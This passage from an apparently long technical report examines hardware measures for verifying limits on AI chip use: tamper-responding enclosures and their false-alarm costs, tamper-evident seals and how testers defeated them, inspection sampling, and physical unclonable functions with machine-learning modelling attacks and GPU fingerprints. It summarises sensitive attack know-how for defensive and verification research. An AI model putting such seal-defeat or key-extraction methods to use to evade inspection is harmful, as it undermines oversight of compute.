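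Poor construction was one cause, and the banks' choice of cards was another. Encrypting the PIN would have made the exposed wire much less useful, but British banks had issued cheaper cards that did not support encryption. The chip also held a copy of the data on the magnetic strip. Visa had recommended replacing part of that copy in 2002, but *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) reports that some banks were still issuing cards with an exact copy in 2008. More mesh would not have fixed everything, since any terminal needs an open slot for the card. The researchers expected that a thin circuit hidden in the slot could read the same data, although they had not built one.

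Drimer and colleagues blame the incentives behind certification. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. The bank approves the terminal and the merchant buys it, but British banks often held customers responsible when criminals used their PINs. So the people who chose the protection did not bear most of the loss when it failed.

The researchers told the companies and authorities about the attack in November 2007. APACS, the British banks' trade association, refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that the attack was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had easier methods. It also called the number of compromised terminals minimal, although a court had recently convicted a defendant of £2 million of fraud involving tampered terminals. APACS would not name the laboratory that had evaluated the Ingenico or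 publish its report. GCHQ, which oversees certification in Britain under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, said the terminal had been "evaluated" under the scheme but never "certified", so GCHQ had no responsibility for it.

### The cost of false alarms

Cold storage or a clumsy battery change could trigger the 4758's tamper response by mistake and erase an honest user's keys. Smith and Weingart wanted to restore such cards, but a genuine card that has erased its secrets cannot be reliably distinguished from an altered one. They designed a way to restore a card using a permanent secret in one of its components. The restored card would have carried a certificate warning of its history. An attacker could still dismantle a card, extract the permanent secret and use it to pass off a fake as genuine. IBM's support team decided not to offer the procedure.

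Suppose a company owns 100,000 modules worth $30,000 each, and 0.1% of them trigger falsely each year. If nobody can revive them, the yearly loss is

100,000 × 0.001 × $30,000 = $3 million.

That is 100 modules a year. The table shows how the loss changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming the company replaces every lost module.

| False alarms per module per year | Modules lost per year | Yearly loss | Five-year loss as a share of the fleet's $3 billion value |
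|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | $300,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100 | $3 million | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | $30 million | 5% |

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a proposal for building rules into AI hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess that buyers would accept a whole system that added 1–2% to costs in typical conditions, or 5% if regulations required it. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would use up a quarter to a half of the lower allowance over five years. A rate of 1% a year would use up all of the higher one, leaving nothing to pay for the enclosures. These figures leave out the work lost when a module shuts down mid-job.

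If the manufacturer replaces lost modules free of charge, attackers can claim that their failed attempts were false alarms. An attack that works one time in ten would ruin nine modules on average for each success, which would cost the attacker $270,000 without free replacements. If the manufacturer replaces none, honest customers must pay for modules lost to real false alarms.

### Alternatives to a battery and a fixed mesh

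Part of this problem comes from the battery. A module like the 4758 has to guard its keys continuously, even while being shipped in cold weather, and it loses them if the battery fails. A module can avoid this by generating its key from the foil that encloses it. Tiny manufacturing differences give each foil a unique pattern of electrical properties, which makes it a kind of physical unclonable function (PUF). The module measures the pattern when it starts, calculates the key and uses it to decrypt its software. When the power is off, the memory contains no key. If someone has drilled through the foil, the measurements change and the module can no longer calculate the key.

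Temperature and age also change the measurements slightly, so the calculation has to tolerate small errors. Too much tolerance would let a fine hole pass as normal variation, and too little would lock out honest owners. The foil protects the key only while the module is off. Once it is running, the key is in memory, and the module still has to detect an attack and erase the key in time.

Radio monitoring can cover a larger space, such as a whole server case. A transmitter inside the metal case sends a signal, and a receiver records how it reflects from the walls and components. A probe pushed through a ventilation hole changes the reflections. The electronics don't have to be wrapped, and air can still flow. But spinning fans, warming parts and shifting cables also change the reflections, and the sensor has to distinguish these changes from those caused by a thin needle. It also must have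 power whenever the case needs guarding.

A third approach spins the mesh quickly around the module, so that an attacker cannot work patiently on one spot. A motion sensor can trigger erasure if the mesh slows down. A coarse, cheap mesh may then protect the module as well as a very fine fixed one, and its gaps let air through. The drawback is that the motor and bearings must run for years, and wear in either could cause a false alarm.

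### Sealing a GPU server

A server full of GPUs is much harder to enclose than a bank's security card. The 4758 contained one 66 MHz processor, whereas a single data-centre GPU can give off hundreds of watts. Resin and several layers of plastic film would trap that heat. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling and adds little resistance to heat flow. But vents and coolant pipes create openings that sensors have to monitor.

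Cables create more openings in the enclosure. IBM could run every connection through one flat cable, but GPUs working on a large AI model exchange data over many fast links. Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to fit standard racks and connectors without noticeably slowing this traffic. Data crossing the enclosure's boundary also needs encryption, or an attacker can bypass the enclosure by tapping the cable, as the Cambridge researchers did with the payment terminals.

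How much of this an enclosure needs depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking what a GPU has already done, as long as nobody can tamper with many GPUs unnoticed. A limit on future use needs a stronger response, because an owner willing to be caught could break the enclosure and keep computing. They propose permanently disabling the GPU in that case, which would make each false alarm at least as expensive as in the calculation above.

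Repairs could cost far more than false alarms. Suppose the same 100,000 GPUs sit in 12,500 sealed servers of eight, and one GPU fails in 5% of the servers each year. If nobody may open a server, and the owner scraps each one that develops a fault, the yearly loss is

12,500 × 0.05 × 8 × $30,000 = $150 million.

If the owner leaves the dead GPU in place and keeps using the other seven, the loss falls to $18.75 million. Petrie and Aarne suggest configuring systems to tolerate partial failures in this way, or allowing regular maintenance. Maintenance would save more of the hardware, but a technician would have to open the enclosure, replace the part and load new keys. The party that set the limit would have to trust that technician, as banks once had to trust the engineers who changed the batteries in their security modules.

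## Tamper-evident seals: laboratory tests and inspections

A tamper-evident seal costs far less than an enclosure that erases its keys, and a technician can break the seal to make a repair and fit a new one. But a seal doesn't prevent anyone from opening the device, and a broken seal helps only if an inspector knows how it looked when intact and can act on the finding. In laboratory tests, one person with a few dollars' worth of tools typically defeated a seal in under a minute. The protection therefore comes mostly from the records and inspections that go with a seal. Nuclear inspectors have built these up over decades, but New Jersey's election officials neglected them.

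### Kinds of seal

Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. Tearing it off doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it is missing. To detect replacements, each seal needs its own identity, and its user needs a protected record of which seal belongs on which device.

| Kind of seal | What shows that someone opened it | What identifies it |
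|---|---|---|
| Adhesive label | The label tears or leaves a printed warning on the surface | A serial number |
| Metal cup closed over a wire | A cut wire or a damaged cup | A number and scratches inside the cup |
| Fibre-optic loop | The light from the cable forms a different pattern | The original pattern |
| Electronic seal | A circuit detects a break in a cable | Usually a number in its memory |
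| Body with a random pattern | The pattern no longer matches an earlier photograph | The pattern itself |

A serial number works only if nobody can obtain or print a second seal with the same number. A random pattern is harder to copy because even the manufacturer did not choose it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the COBRA seal, which randomly cuts some of the fibres in a cable when it is closed. An inspector shines a light through the cable and photographs the resulting pattern, then photographs it again on a later visit. The IAEA installs about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually together with metal seals.

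### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston led the best-known tests of seals, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, and later at Argonne National Laboratory. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* describes tests of 94 seal designs, including 28 adhesive labels and three electronic seals. Most of the designs were in wide use. The attacker was one well-practised person with portable, low-cost tools that anyone could buy or have made in an ordinary machine shop. An attack counted as successful only if the usual inspection for that seal would have missed the traces.

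The team defeated all 94 designs and demonstrated 132 attacks in total. The fastest took three seconds and the slowest 125 minutes. By 2010 the team had studied 244 designs, and Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, gave these results:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
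| Cost of repeating the attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

For a typical seal, the one-off cost F in the break-even rule for attackers is therefore about $5, plus 12 minutes of thought, and the cost per device c is nine cents. These figures exclude the practice that some attacks required and the difficulty of reaching the device unobserved. Even so, for an attacker who already holds the device, the penalty for being caught is almost the only deterrent.

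Expensive seals resisted attack hardly any better than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between price and attack time was only 0.10, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each extra dollar added about a quarter of a second to the attack time on average. More advanced technology also helped only slightly. The choice of design still matters, since some seals lasted far longer than others.

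In another test, at a 2006 symposium on seals, 71 experts in tamper detection inspected packages, some of which a student on Johnston's team had tampered with using simple methods. The experts did no better than random guessing.

### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

In 2008 most New Jersey counties used an electronic voting machine that kept no paper record of each vote. Anyone who replaced a chip inside could make it miscount in one election after another, and the machines stood unattended in schools and church basements for days around each election. The state told a court that seals would protect them. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) describes what followed. Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, was an expert witness for the plaintiffs.

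Until that lawsuit, no seal had protected the cover over the vote-counting chips. A different seal secured the cartridge that stored the votes. When the polls closed, poll workers were supposed to cut this seal and write down its number, but they had recorded a number on only half of the 50 forms sampled. Appel and other observers watched five polling places close in November 2008. About half of the teams did not know what to do with the seals, and two left them on the floor. Poll workers had no list of the correct numbers, and their two hours of training covered the entire job. No county clerk ever refused to certify an election over missing seal numbers.

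Each time the plaintiffs' experts reported that they could defeat a set of seals, the state proposed another. Appel removed and replaced one complete set in front of the judge, Linda Feinberg, in less than 45 minutes, although he had practised little on most of the seals. Feinberg found that most of the seals looked unaltered and a few showed minimal damage.

The next set used six kinds of seal in nine places. Johnston testified that this would reduce security, because inspectors could not give much attention to any one seal, and that even nuclear safeguards used three at most. One of the new adhesive seals was so fragile that the state's director of elections spoiled nine in a row before applying one successfully, and that one had gaps that an inspector could have mistaken for tampering.

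In February 2010 Feinberg ordered the state to write rules for using the seals, keep proper records and train its inspectors. The state missed the July deadline and had still not chosen its seals by late September. Appel doubted that even good rules would be enough, because technicians had to open the machines every year or two to change batteries and some attacks avoided the sealed parts. He thought seals could work on a container designed for them, for a limited time and against people with limited access, if the people who find a problem have good reason to report it.

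New Jersey's officials also held the machines and inspected the seals themselves, although the public and the losing candidates were the ones who needed assurance. A company or government that sets a usage limit would face the same conflict of interest if it let the device's owner inspect the seals.

### Whether training helps

Johnston and his colleagues think seals can be useful. Johnston and Warner argue that most attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, as long as the people who install and inspect the seals know the likely attacks and get hands-on training. Johnston and Garcia believed that alert security staff would detect far more tampering. These are informed judgements from people who had defeated hundreds of seals, but they did not measure how much training improves detection.

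At the New Jersey trial, Appel gave Judge Feinberg two seals, one of which he had defeated, before explaining how he had done it. She said, "For the record, I can't see any difference." Her written opinion later described the damage as visible, though subtle. One judge's experience proves little, but it is consistent with the 71 experts' poor result. General expertise may not help much unless the inspector knows what marks a particular attack leaves on a particular seal.

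Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that simple changes to a seal or how it was used could often make it much more effective, but that hardly anyone made them.

Johnston and Warner also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret and delete it when opened. An ordinary seal stores evidence that someone has opened it, which an attacker can hide or repair. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker has no mark to repair and would have to supply the missing secret. The IBM 4758 proves that its enclosure is intact in much the same way. Parts for two of the prototypes cost about $6 and $15, but the electronic versions need batteries and sensors that can raise false alarms. Johnston and Warner complained that nobody was interested in better seals.

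### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It sets its own rules for seals, and its own inspectors return to the sites. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations. An inspector measures or counts the material and seals its container. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the earlier measurement or count is still valid, and the inspector may not need to repeat it.

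The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a metal cup seal since the 1960s. Its staff record the unique markings inside each seal before use. On a later visit, an inspector checks the container and the wire, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna for comparison. The process is slow, and the result arrives after the inspector has left the site. Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an article for the agency's magazine, describes a replacement that inspectors can check on site. They take three reference photographs when they attach the seal and compare them with new ones when they return. The agency planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023.

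In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White, Parada and colleagues (2024) recommend replacing seals regularly even if they look intact. A seal that stays in place for years gives an attacker more time to plan, and a successful attacker more time to use the opened container. Keeping the same seal design for years also gives attackers more time to plan, and the metal cup seal had been in use for more than 45 years by 2024.

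Cameras and seals protect each other. The agency puts its cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and the cameras can record someone approaching a sealed container between visits. To hide an intrusion, an attacker would have to defeat the camera as well as repair the seal. Inspectors then compare what they find with the site's records.

This system has weaknesses too. Johnston and Warner report that 19% of the 244 designs they tested play a role in nuclear safeguards, so a seal's use there does not show that it is strong. Seals also cannot help detect material that a country has never declared. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the agency's early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s.

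### How many devices to inspect

Inspecting every device is expensive, but a random sample can be enough to expose tampering on a large scale. Suppose an owner has N devices and has secretly opened K of them. Inspectors choose n at random and recognise a defeated seal with probability q. The chance that they choose a particular opened device and notice the tampering is qn/N, so the chance of catching at least one is approximately

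1 − (1 − qn/N)^K.

If the owner has opened 100 of 10,000 devices and the inspectors examine 300, each opened device has a 3% chance of being in the sample. If the inspectors recognise every defeated seal, they catch at least one opened device with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they recognise only half of the defeated seals, this probability falls to 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%, and they need to examine about 600 devices to restore it to 95%.

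| Devices opened, out of 10,000 | Chance of detection with 300 inspected, all defeats recognised | Chance with 300 inspected, half recognised | Sample needed for 95%, half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% | About 600 |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | About 5,200 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | Impossible |

The number of devices inspectors need to sample depends much more on the share opened than on the size of the fleet. If the owner has opened 1% of 100,000 devices, a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming inspectors recognize every opened device they examine. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who needs thousands of altered chips for a large computing job, but badly if opening a single device is enough. It was enough for the attackers who could take an Intel attestation key from one server and use it to vouch for any number of fake machines.

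The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. The inspectors may instead have a 50% chance of knowing the attacker's method, and miss every defeated seal if they don't. The probability of detection with 300 devices is then half of 95%, or about 48%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50%. In that case, the money would be better spent on training or on a second kind of seal that the same method cannot defeat.

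False alarms also limit sampling. If the owner has opened 1% of the fleet, a sample of 300 contains three opened devices on average. If 1% of intact seals also look damaged, the inspectors will find about three of those too. White and colleagues had false alarms with an experimental seal that turns black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour after assembly and four more did when the researchers inserted the wire. Later versions with openings for the wire could darken enough within three or four months to look tampered with. An inspector who finds a suspicious seal therefore needs another test before accusing the owner.

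Random selection helps only if the owner cannot predict it, because an owner who learns the list in advance can make sure that all 300 devices are intact. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore recommends short-notice inspections at random times. Inspectors should also choose the devices after they arrive and prevent the owner from swapping them. Otherwise the owner may show them substitutes. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that smugglers did this by putting real serial-number labels on dummy AI servers before a US export inspection.

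A second surprise visit, with a new random sample of 300, would raise the 78% chance to about 95%. This assumes that the opened devices are still there and that the inspectors' mistakes are independent.

### Sealing AI servers

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed inspecting a sample of AI chips to find out whether their owners had interfered with the chips' records of their computations. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the owner could remove any storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site. The second option might suit an owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors inside the building.

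According to the proposal, most hardware attacks would damage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This is plausible for attacks that cut into the chip itself. But the interposers used in Battering RAM and TEE.fail sat between the memory and its socket, so an owner could remove one before an inspection and leave the processor undamaged. To reveal such an attack, a seal would have to cover the memory sockets or the whole server case. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining TEE attestation with tamper evidence, other sensors and the work of intelligence agencies while more trustworthy hardware is being developed.

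Most existing hardware is not ready for tamper inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that checking for tampering is easy only if the chips were built to be tamper-evident. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the design of suitable tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

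The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends examining critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These may find changes that a neatly replaced seal would hide, but they take longer than looking at a label, so inspectors with a fixed budget would have to examine fewer devices. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then asking a powered-on chip for a cryptographic attestation. The attestation would reveal a forged label, but not whether someone had attached an interposer earlier.

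Legitimate repairs would break some seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia data-centre GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, and each replacement could mean breaking a seal. An owner could use any of these repairs as cover for tampering unless a trusted technician looked inside before fitting the new seal.

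## Chip fingerprints: from physical unclonable functions to GPUs

A smuggler can move a serial-number label from a server to a dummy, but the identity of the chip inside is harder to transfer. Chips of the same design differ slightly in the size of their wires and transistors, and therefore in speed. A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns accidental differences like these into an identity or a source of keys. The foil that can enclose a security module is one example. A chip with a PUF doesn't need a permanently stored secret like the root seed in AMD's Milan processors.

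Despite their name, physical unclonable functions (PUFs) can sometimes be cloned. Researchers can predict the responses of many PUFs in software, and in 2013 a team physically copied one chip's response to another chip. Ordinary GPUs also have fingerprints. Tee and Happel (2026) used them to tell apart 24 GPUs of the same model in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, but they have not yet tested whether an owner could imitate a GPU's fingerprint.

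### A block of epoxy and a loop of wire

In 2002 Ravikanth Pappu and three colleagues at MIT made a device from a small block of clear epoxy containing glass spheres. MIT News presented it as a physical version of the one-way functions used in cryptography, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. A laser beam passing through the block makes a speckled pattern that depends on the positions of the spheres and the angle of the beam. The team photographed the pattern and reduced it to 2,400 bits.

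Patterns from different blocks, or from one block at different angles, differed in about half of their bits. Repeated readings of the same pattern differed in about a quarter of their bits after routine handling of the block. The team therefore set the limit for accepting a block at a 41% difference. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide changed 46% of the bits, so the test could also detect tampering. The materials cost about one cent.

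The beam's angle and position are the challenge, and the pattern is the response. Before issuing a card, a bank could record the card's responses to many challenges, then later ask for one of them. It would use each challenge only once, as a verifier does with a nonce.

Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, applied the idea to ordinary chips. They wanted a cheap alternative to tamper-responding enclosures such as IBM's. They programmed the same circuit into several identical chips and measured how fast a signal travelled around loops in each one. Warming a chip from 25°C to 50°C changed the speed by about 5%, enough to hide the differences between chips. Dividing the speed of one loop by that of another on the same chip cancelled most of this effect, leaving a change of about 0.01%, while the chips differed from each other by 0.5% to 3%.

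Gassend and colleagues took the differences between chips to be about 100 times the noise. In that case, one measurement yields up to

½ log₂(1 + 100) ≈ 3.3 bits,

and ten measurements yield 33 bits, enough to distinguish about 10 billion chips. This was an extrapolation from a handful of chips. They suggested using the method to authenticate smartcards and to make software run on only one processor, which is a usage limit.

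### Answering challenges or making a key

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, distinguish strong PUFs, which accept many challenges, from weak PUFs, which accept only one or a few. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the number of challenges, not how secure the designs are.

| | Strong PUF | Weak PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Proves the chip's identity | Regenerates a key each time the chip starts |
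| Where the response goes | To the verifier | Nowhere outside the chip |
| Who deals with errors | The verifier can tolerate some | The chip must correct them all |
| Typical attack | Learning to predict the responses | Reading the response or key inside the chip |

A strong PUF appeals to designers of cheap devices because the chip does not have to do any cryptography. But the verifier has to keep its list of recorded responses secret, and eventually runs out of them. A weak PUF replaces the memory that would otherwise store a key, and the rest of the system can use the key as usual, for example to sign attestations.

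### Why a racing circuit is predictable

The best-studied strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. It sends two electrical signals through a chain of stages at the same time. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths at one stage. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrives first. A chain of 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, too many for anyone to record every response.

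The responses are closely related, however. In the additive delay model, each stage contributes a small delay to the final gap between the signals, and every later swap reverses its effect. If cᵢ is 1 when the signals keep to their paths at stage i and −1 when they swap, the response is

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N), where xᵢ = cᵢ × cᵢ₊₁ × … × c_N.

The weights w come from manufacturing and differ from chip to chip. Anyone who sees the challenge can calculate the x values. An invented chip with three stages and weights of 3, −4 and 2 would respond as follows:

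| Challenge | x values | Weighted sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | +1 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | −3 − 4 + 2 = −5 | −1 |
| 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | −3 + 4 + 2 = 3 | +1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 + 4 − 2 = −1 | −1 |

An attacker who sees only the challenges and responses can infer from the first two rows that w₁ is positive, because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is positive and −w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is negative. The attacker could also have predicted the fourth response from the first, because the two are always opposite, whatever the weights are.

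With 64 stages, a computer can do the same by searching for weights that fit all the known examples. The weights only have to give the same signs, so they can differ from the real delays. Rührmair and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on a PC worth less than €1,000. For a 64-stage arbiter PUF, 640 challenge-response pairs were enough to predict new responses with 95% accuracy. They reached 99% with 2,555 pairs and 99.9% with 18,050, and the longest calculation took 0.6 seconds. Doubling the number of stages to 128 roughly doubled the pairs needed, although it squared the number of possible challenges.

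A real 64-stage arbiter PUF repeats only about 95% of its responses when the temperature changes by 45°C. A verifier that tolerates this error rate would also accept the software imitation. The 2010 results came from simulated chips, but Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013) got very similar results in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, using more than four million challenge-response pairs from real chips.

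In 2002, Gassend and colleagues had identified such model-building as the most plausible attack. Their tests suggested that an additive model might break a simple circuit. They expected more complicated circuits to resist the attack because it would require an extremely precise model, and they asked for more research.

### New designs and new models

Designers responded by making the relationship between challenge and response less regular. An XOR arbiter PUF gives the same challenge to several chains and combines their outputs into one bit, so an attacker never sees any chain's own response. This slowed Rührmair and colleagues down considerably:

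| 64-stage design | Pairs needed for 99% accuracy | Training time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| Four chains | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| Five chains | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Six chains | 200,000 | 31 hours |

Adding chains indefinitely isn't practical, because an error in any chain can flip the combined bit. If each chain is independently wrong 5% of the time, the combined output of six chains is wrong about 23% of the time. Rührmair and colleagues thought longer chains could help, since they made the attack harder without making the responses less stable.

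*The Interpose PUF* (2019) proposed a design meant to resist the best attacks then known. It feeds the output of one group of chains into the challenge of a second group. In *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (2020), Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues modelled the two groups separately and predicted the responses of simulated versions with more than 95% accuracy. Their hardest cases took up to 750 million pairs and one to eight weeks of computing. In *Neural-Network-Based Modeling Attacks on XOR Arbiter PUFs Revisited* (2021), Wisiol, Mursi and colleagues found that neural networks could attack both XOR and interpose designs with orders of magnitude fewer pairs than earlier methods.

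*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) argues that prediction accuracy is misleading unless researchers also report how many challenge-response pairs the attack needed. That number matters most when the attacker has the device only briefly or can only listen to its normal traffic. Requiring many pairs does little to stop an owner, because a chip that answers a million challenges a second would supply 750 million pairs in 12.5 minutes.

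Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, describe another design that was proposed in 2020 and that others broke in 2024. They warn that a PUF can pass tests of randomness and uniqueness and still be easy to model. A new design may also look safe only because nobody has adapted an attack to it yet. They propose calculating how well any attacker could predict a response from a given set of challenge-response pairs, without training a particular model. This calculation would be a better basis for trust than a list of failed attacks.

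A designer can also hide the raw responses. Gassend and colleagues proposed passing them through a hash function inside the chip, so an attacker no longer sees the sign of a simple sum. This blocks modelling from the outside, but the chip must first correct every error, because one wrong bit changes the whole hash. An attacker who can probe the wires between the PUF and the hash circuit can still collect the raw responses. The chip also needs the cryptographic circuitry that strong PUFs were supposed to make unnecessary.

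### A key from memory cells

The SRAM PUF is a weak PUF that uses static memory, which most processors already contain. Each memory cell has two nearly identical halves, and the slight mismatch between them determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Most cells settle at the same value nearly every time, but in a few the halves are so evenly matched that the value varies.

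The chip must therefore get the same key from slightly different readings. During enrolment, usually at the factory, it reads the cells and chooses a random key. In the simplest scheme, it repeats each key bit five times and combines the copies with the starting values of five cells using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The chip stores the result, called helper data, in ordinary memory and erases the key. At each later start, it combines the helper data with a new reading using XOR and recovers each key bit by taking the majority value of its five copies.

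In this invented example, one cell flips in the first group, two in the second and three in the third:

| | First key bit | Second key bit | Third key bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bit, repeated | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Cells at enrolment | 01101 | 11010 | 00110 |
| Helper data | 10010 | 11010 | 11001 |
| Cells at a later start | 01001 | 10011 | 11010 |
| Later cells XOR helper data | 11011 | 01001 | 00011 |
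| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |

The helper data can be public only if it doesn't reveal the key. An attacker who sees the first group's helper data, 10010, can tell that the cells started as either 10010, with a key bit of 0, or 01101, with a key bit of 1. If cells start as 0 and 1 equally often, both possibilities are equally likely. If 60% of cells start as 1, the second is more likely because it has more 1s, and an attacker who guesses that the key bit is 1 will be right 60% of the time. Designers must therefore measure this bias and allow for it, for example by deriving the final key from a longer secret.

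One wrong bit makes a key useless, so five cells per bit are far too few for a real product. The next table shows how often a 128-bit key would be wrong if each cell flipped independently.

| Cells per key bit | Cells needed | Wrong keys if 10% of cells flip | Wrong keys if 15% of cells flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 67% | 97% |
| 15 | 1,920 | 0.43% | 7.5% |
| 25 | 3,200 | 0.002% | 0.22% |

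Error rates are typically a few per cent at steady room temperature and higher across a product's full temperature range. Designers often allow for about 15%. Commercial chips use more efficient codes than simple repetition, but these codes must also handle the worst conditions the chip will meet, or an honest owner could lose access in cold weather.

Ageing adds more errors. A transistor that stays switched on for years weakens, so a cell that keeps holding its starting value becomes less likely to start with that value again. The chip can counter this by writing the opposite values into the cells after reading them, much as the IBM 4758 periodically inverted its stored bits.

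SRAM PUFs have been in commercial products for more than a decade. Intrinsic ID, a Dutch company that the chip-design firm Synopsys bought in 2024, licensed the technology to makers of smartcards, microcontrollers and programmable chips. These products use the PUF to protect keys, so the modelling attacks on arbiter PUFs don't apply to them. An attacker has to get at the cells or the key inside the chip.

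### Copying the response and stealing the key

In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues in Berlin showed that someone with laboratory equipment could copy an SRAM PUF. They determined the starting values of one chip's memory, then used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip's memory cells so that it gave the same response as the first.

This disproved the claim that nobody could make a physical copy, but each copy is still expensive because the attacker has to read the target chip and edit another one to match. An attacker who wants only the key doesn't need a copy. Rührmair and colleagues pointed out the same year that probing a memory cell's output as the chip reads it can be enough to break the system.

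A PUF also cannot protect a key once the chip starts using it. TEE.fail would have exposed Intel's signing key just as easily if the key had come from a PUF. Power analysis and badly written commands, like those in the IBM 4758's banking program, can also expose a key just as easily when it comes from a PUF.

Apart from the foil enclosures, PUFs do not normally react to an intruder either. For enforcing a usage limit, a PUF on an ordinary chip mainly makes it harder to steal a key from a device that is switched off, but the owner of a working computer can avoid this obstacle by switching it on.

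### Fingerprints in ordinary GPUs

A GPU contains many copies of the same processing unit, and manufacturing makes some slightly faster than others. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used these differences to distinguish GPUs of the same model through a web browser, although GPUs were not designed as PUFs. It borrowed the idea of a race from the arbiter PUF. A web page asks the GPU to draw a set of points and gives some of its units a slow calculation. The total drawing time depends on the slowest unit, so repeating the test with different units produces a series of timings that serves as a fingerprint.

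More direct access gives more precise measurements. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two Nvidia L40 GPUs by timing how long each processing unit took to read from a shared cache. The averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the differences between corresponding units had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, about 2,000 times the measurement noise. Part of the difference probably comes from Nvidia disabling two of the 144 units on each L40 chip, since the disabled pair can vary from chip to chip.

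Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found that a similar map stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy work on one GPU. They also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but those were different products with different numbers of processing units. Their results are better evidence that a fingerprint is stable than that it is unique.

Tee and Happel want to use fingerprints instead of cryptographic keys when checking a GPU's location by signal delay. An owner who extracted a GPU's attestation key could move the GPU and leave a decoy to answer in its place, but a fingerprint has no key to extract.

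A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so Tee and Happel made theirs depend on a challenge. The verifier sends a number called a seed. The GPU's processing units then race to read and increase a shared counter, and the value each unit reads shows its place in the order. The seed determines which thread (a single stream of instructions) in each unit takes part and how long it waits before joining. The GPU repeats the race many times and returns all the results. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would record its results for a set of secret, random seeds, and the verifier would later use each seed only once.

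The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the function ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and two as later checks. The recorded run closest to each check came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they made two checks and kept the better match, they identified the right GPU every time. In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

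### Scale, heat and imitation

The perfect score has a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500 of them. Tee and Happel expect a larger fleet to need more runs per GPU, both at the factory and during each check.

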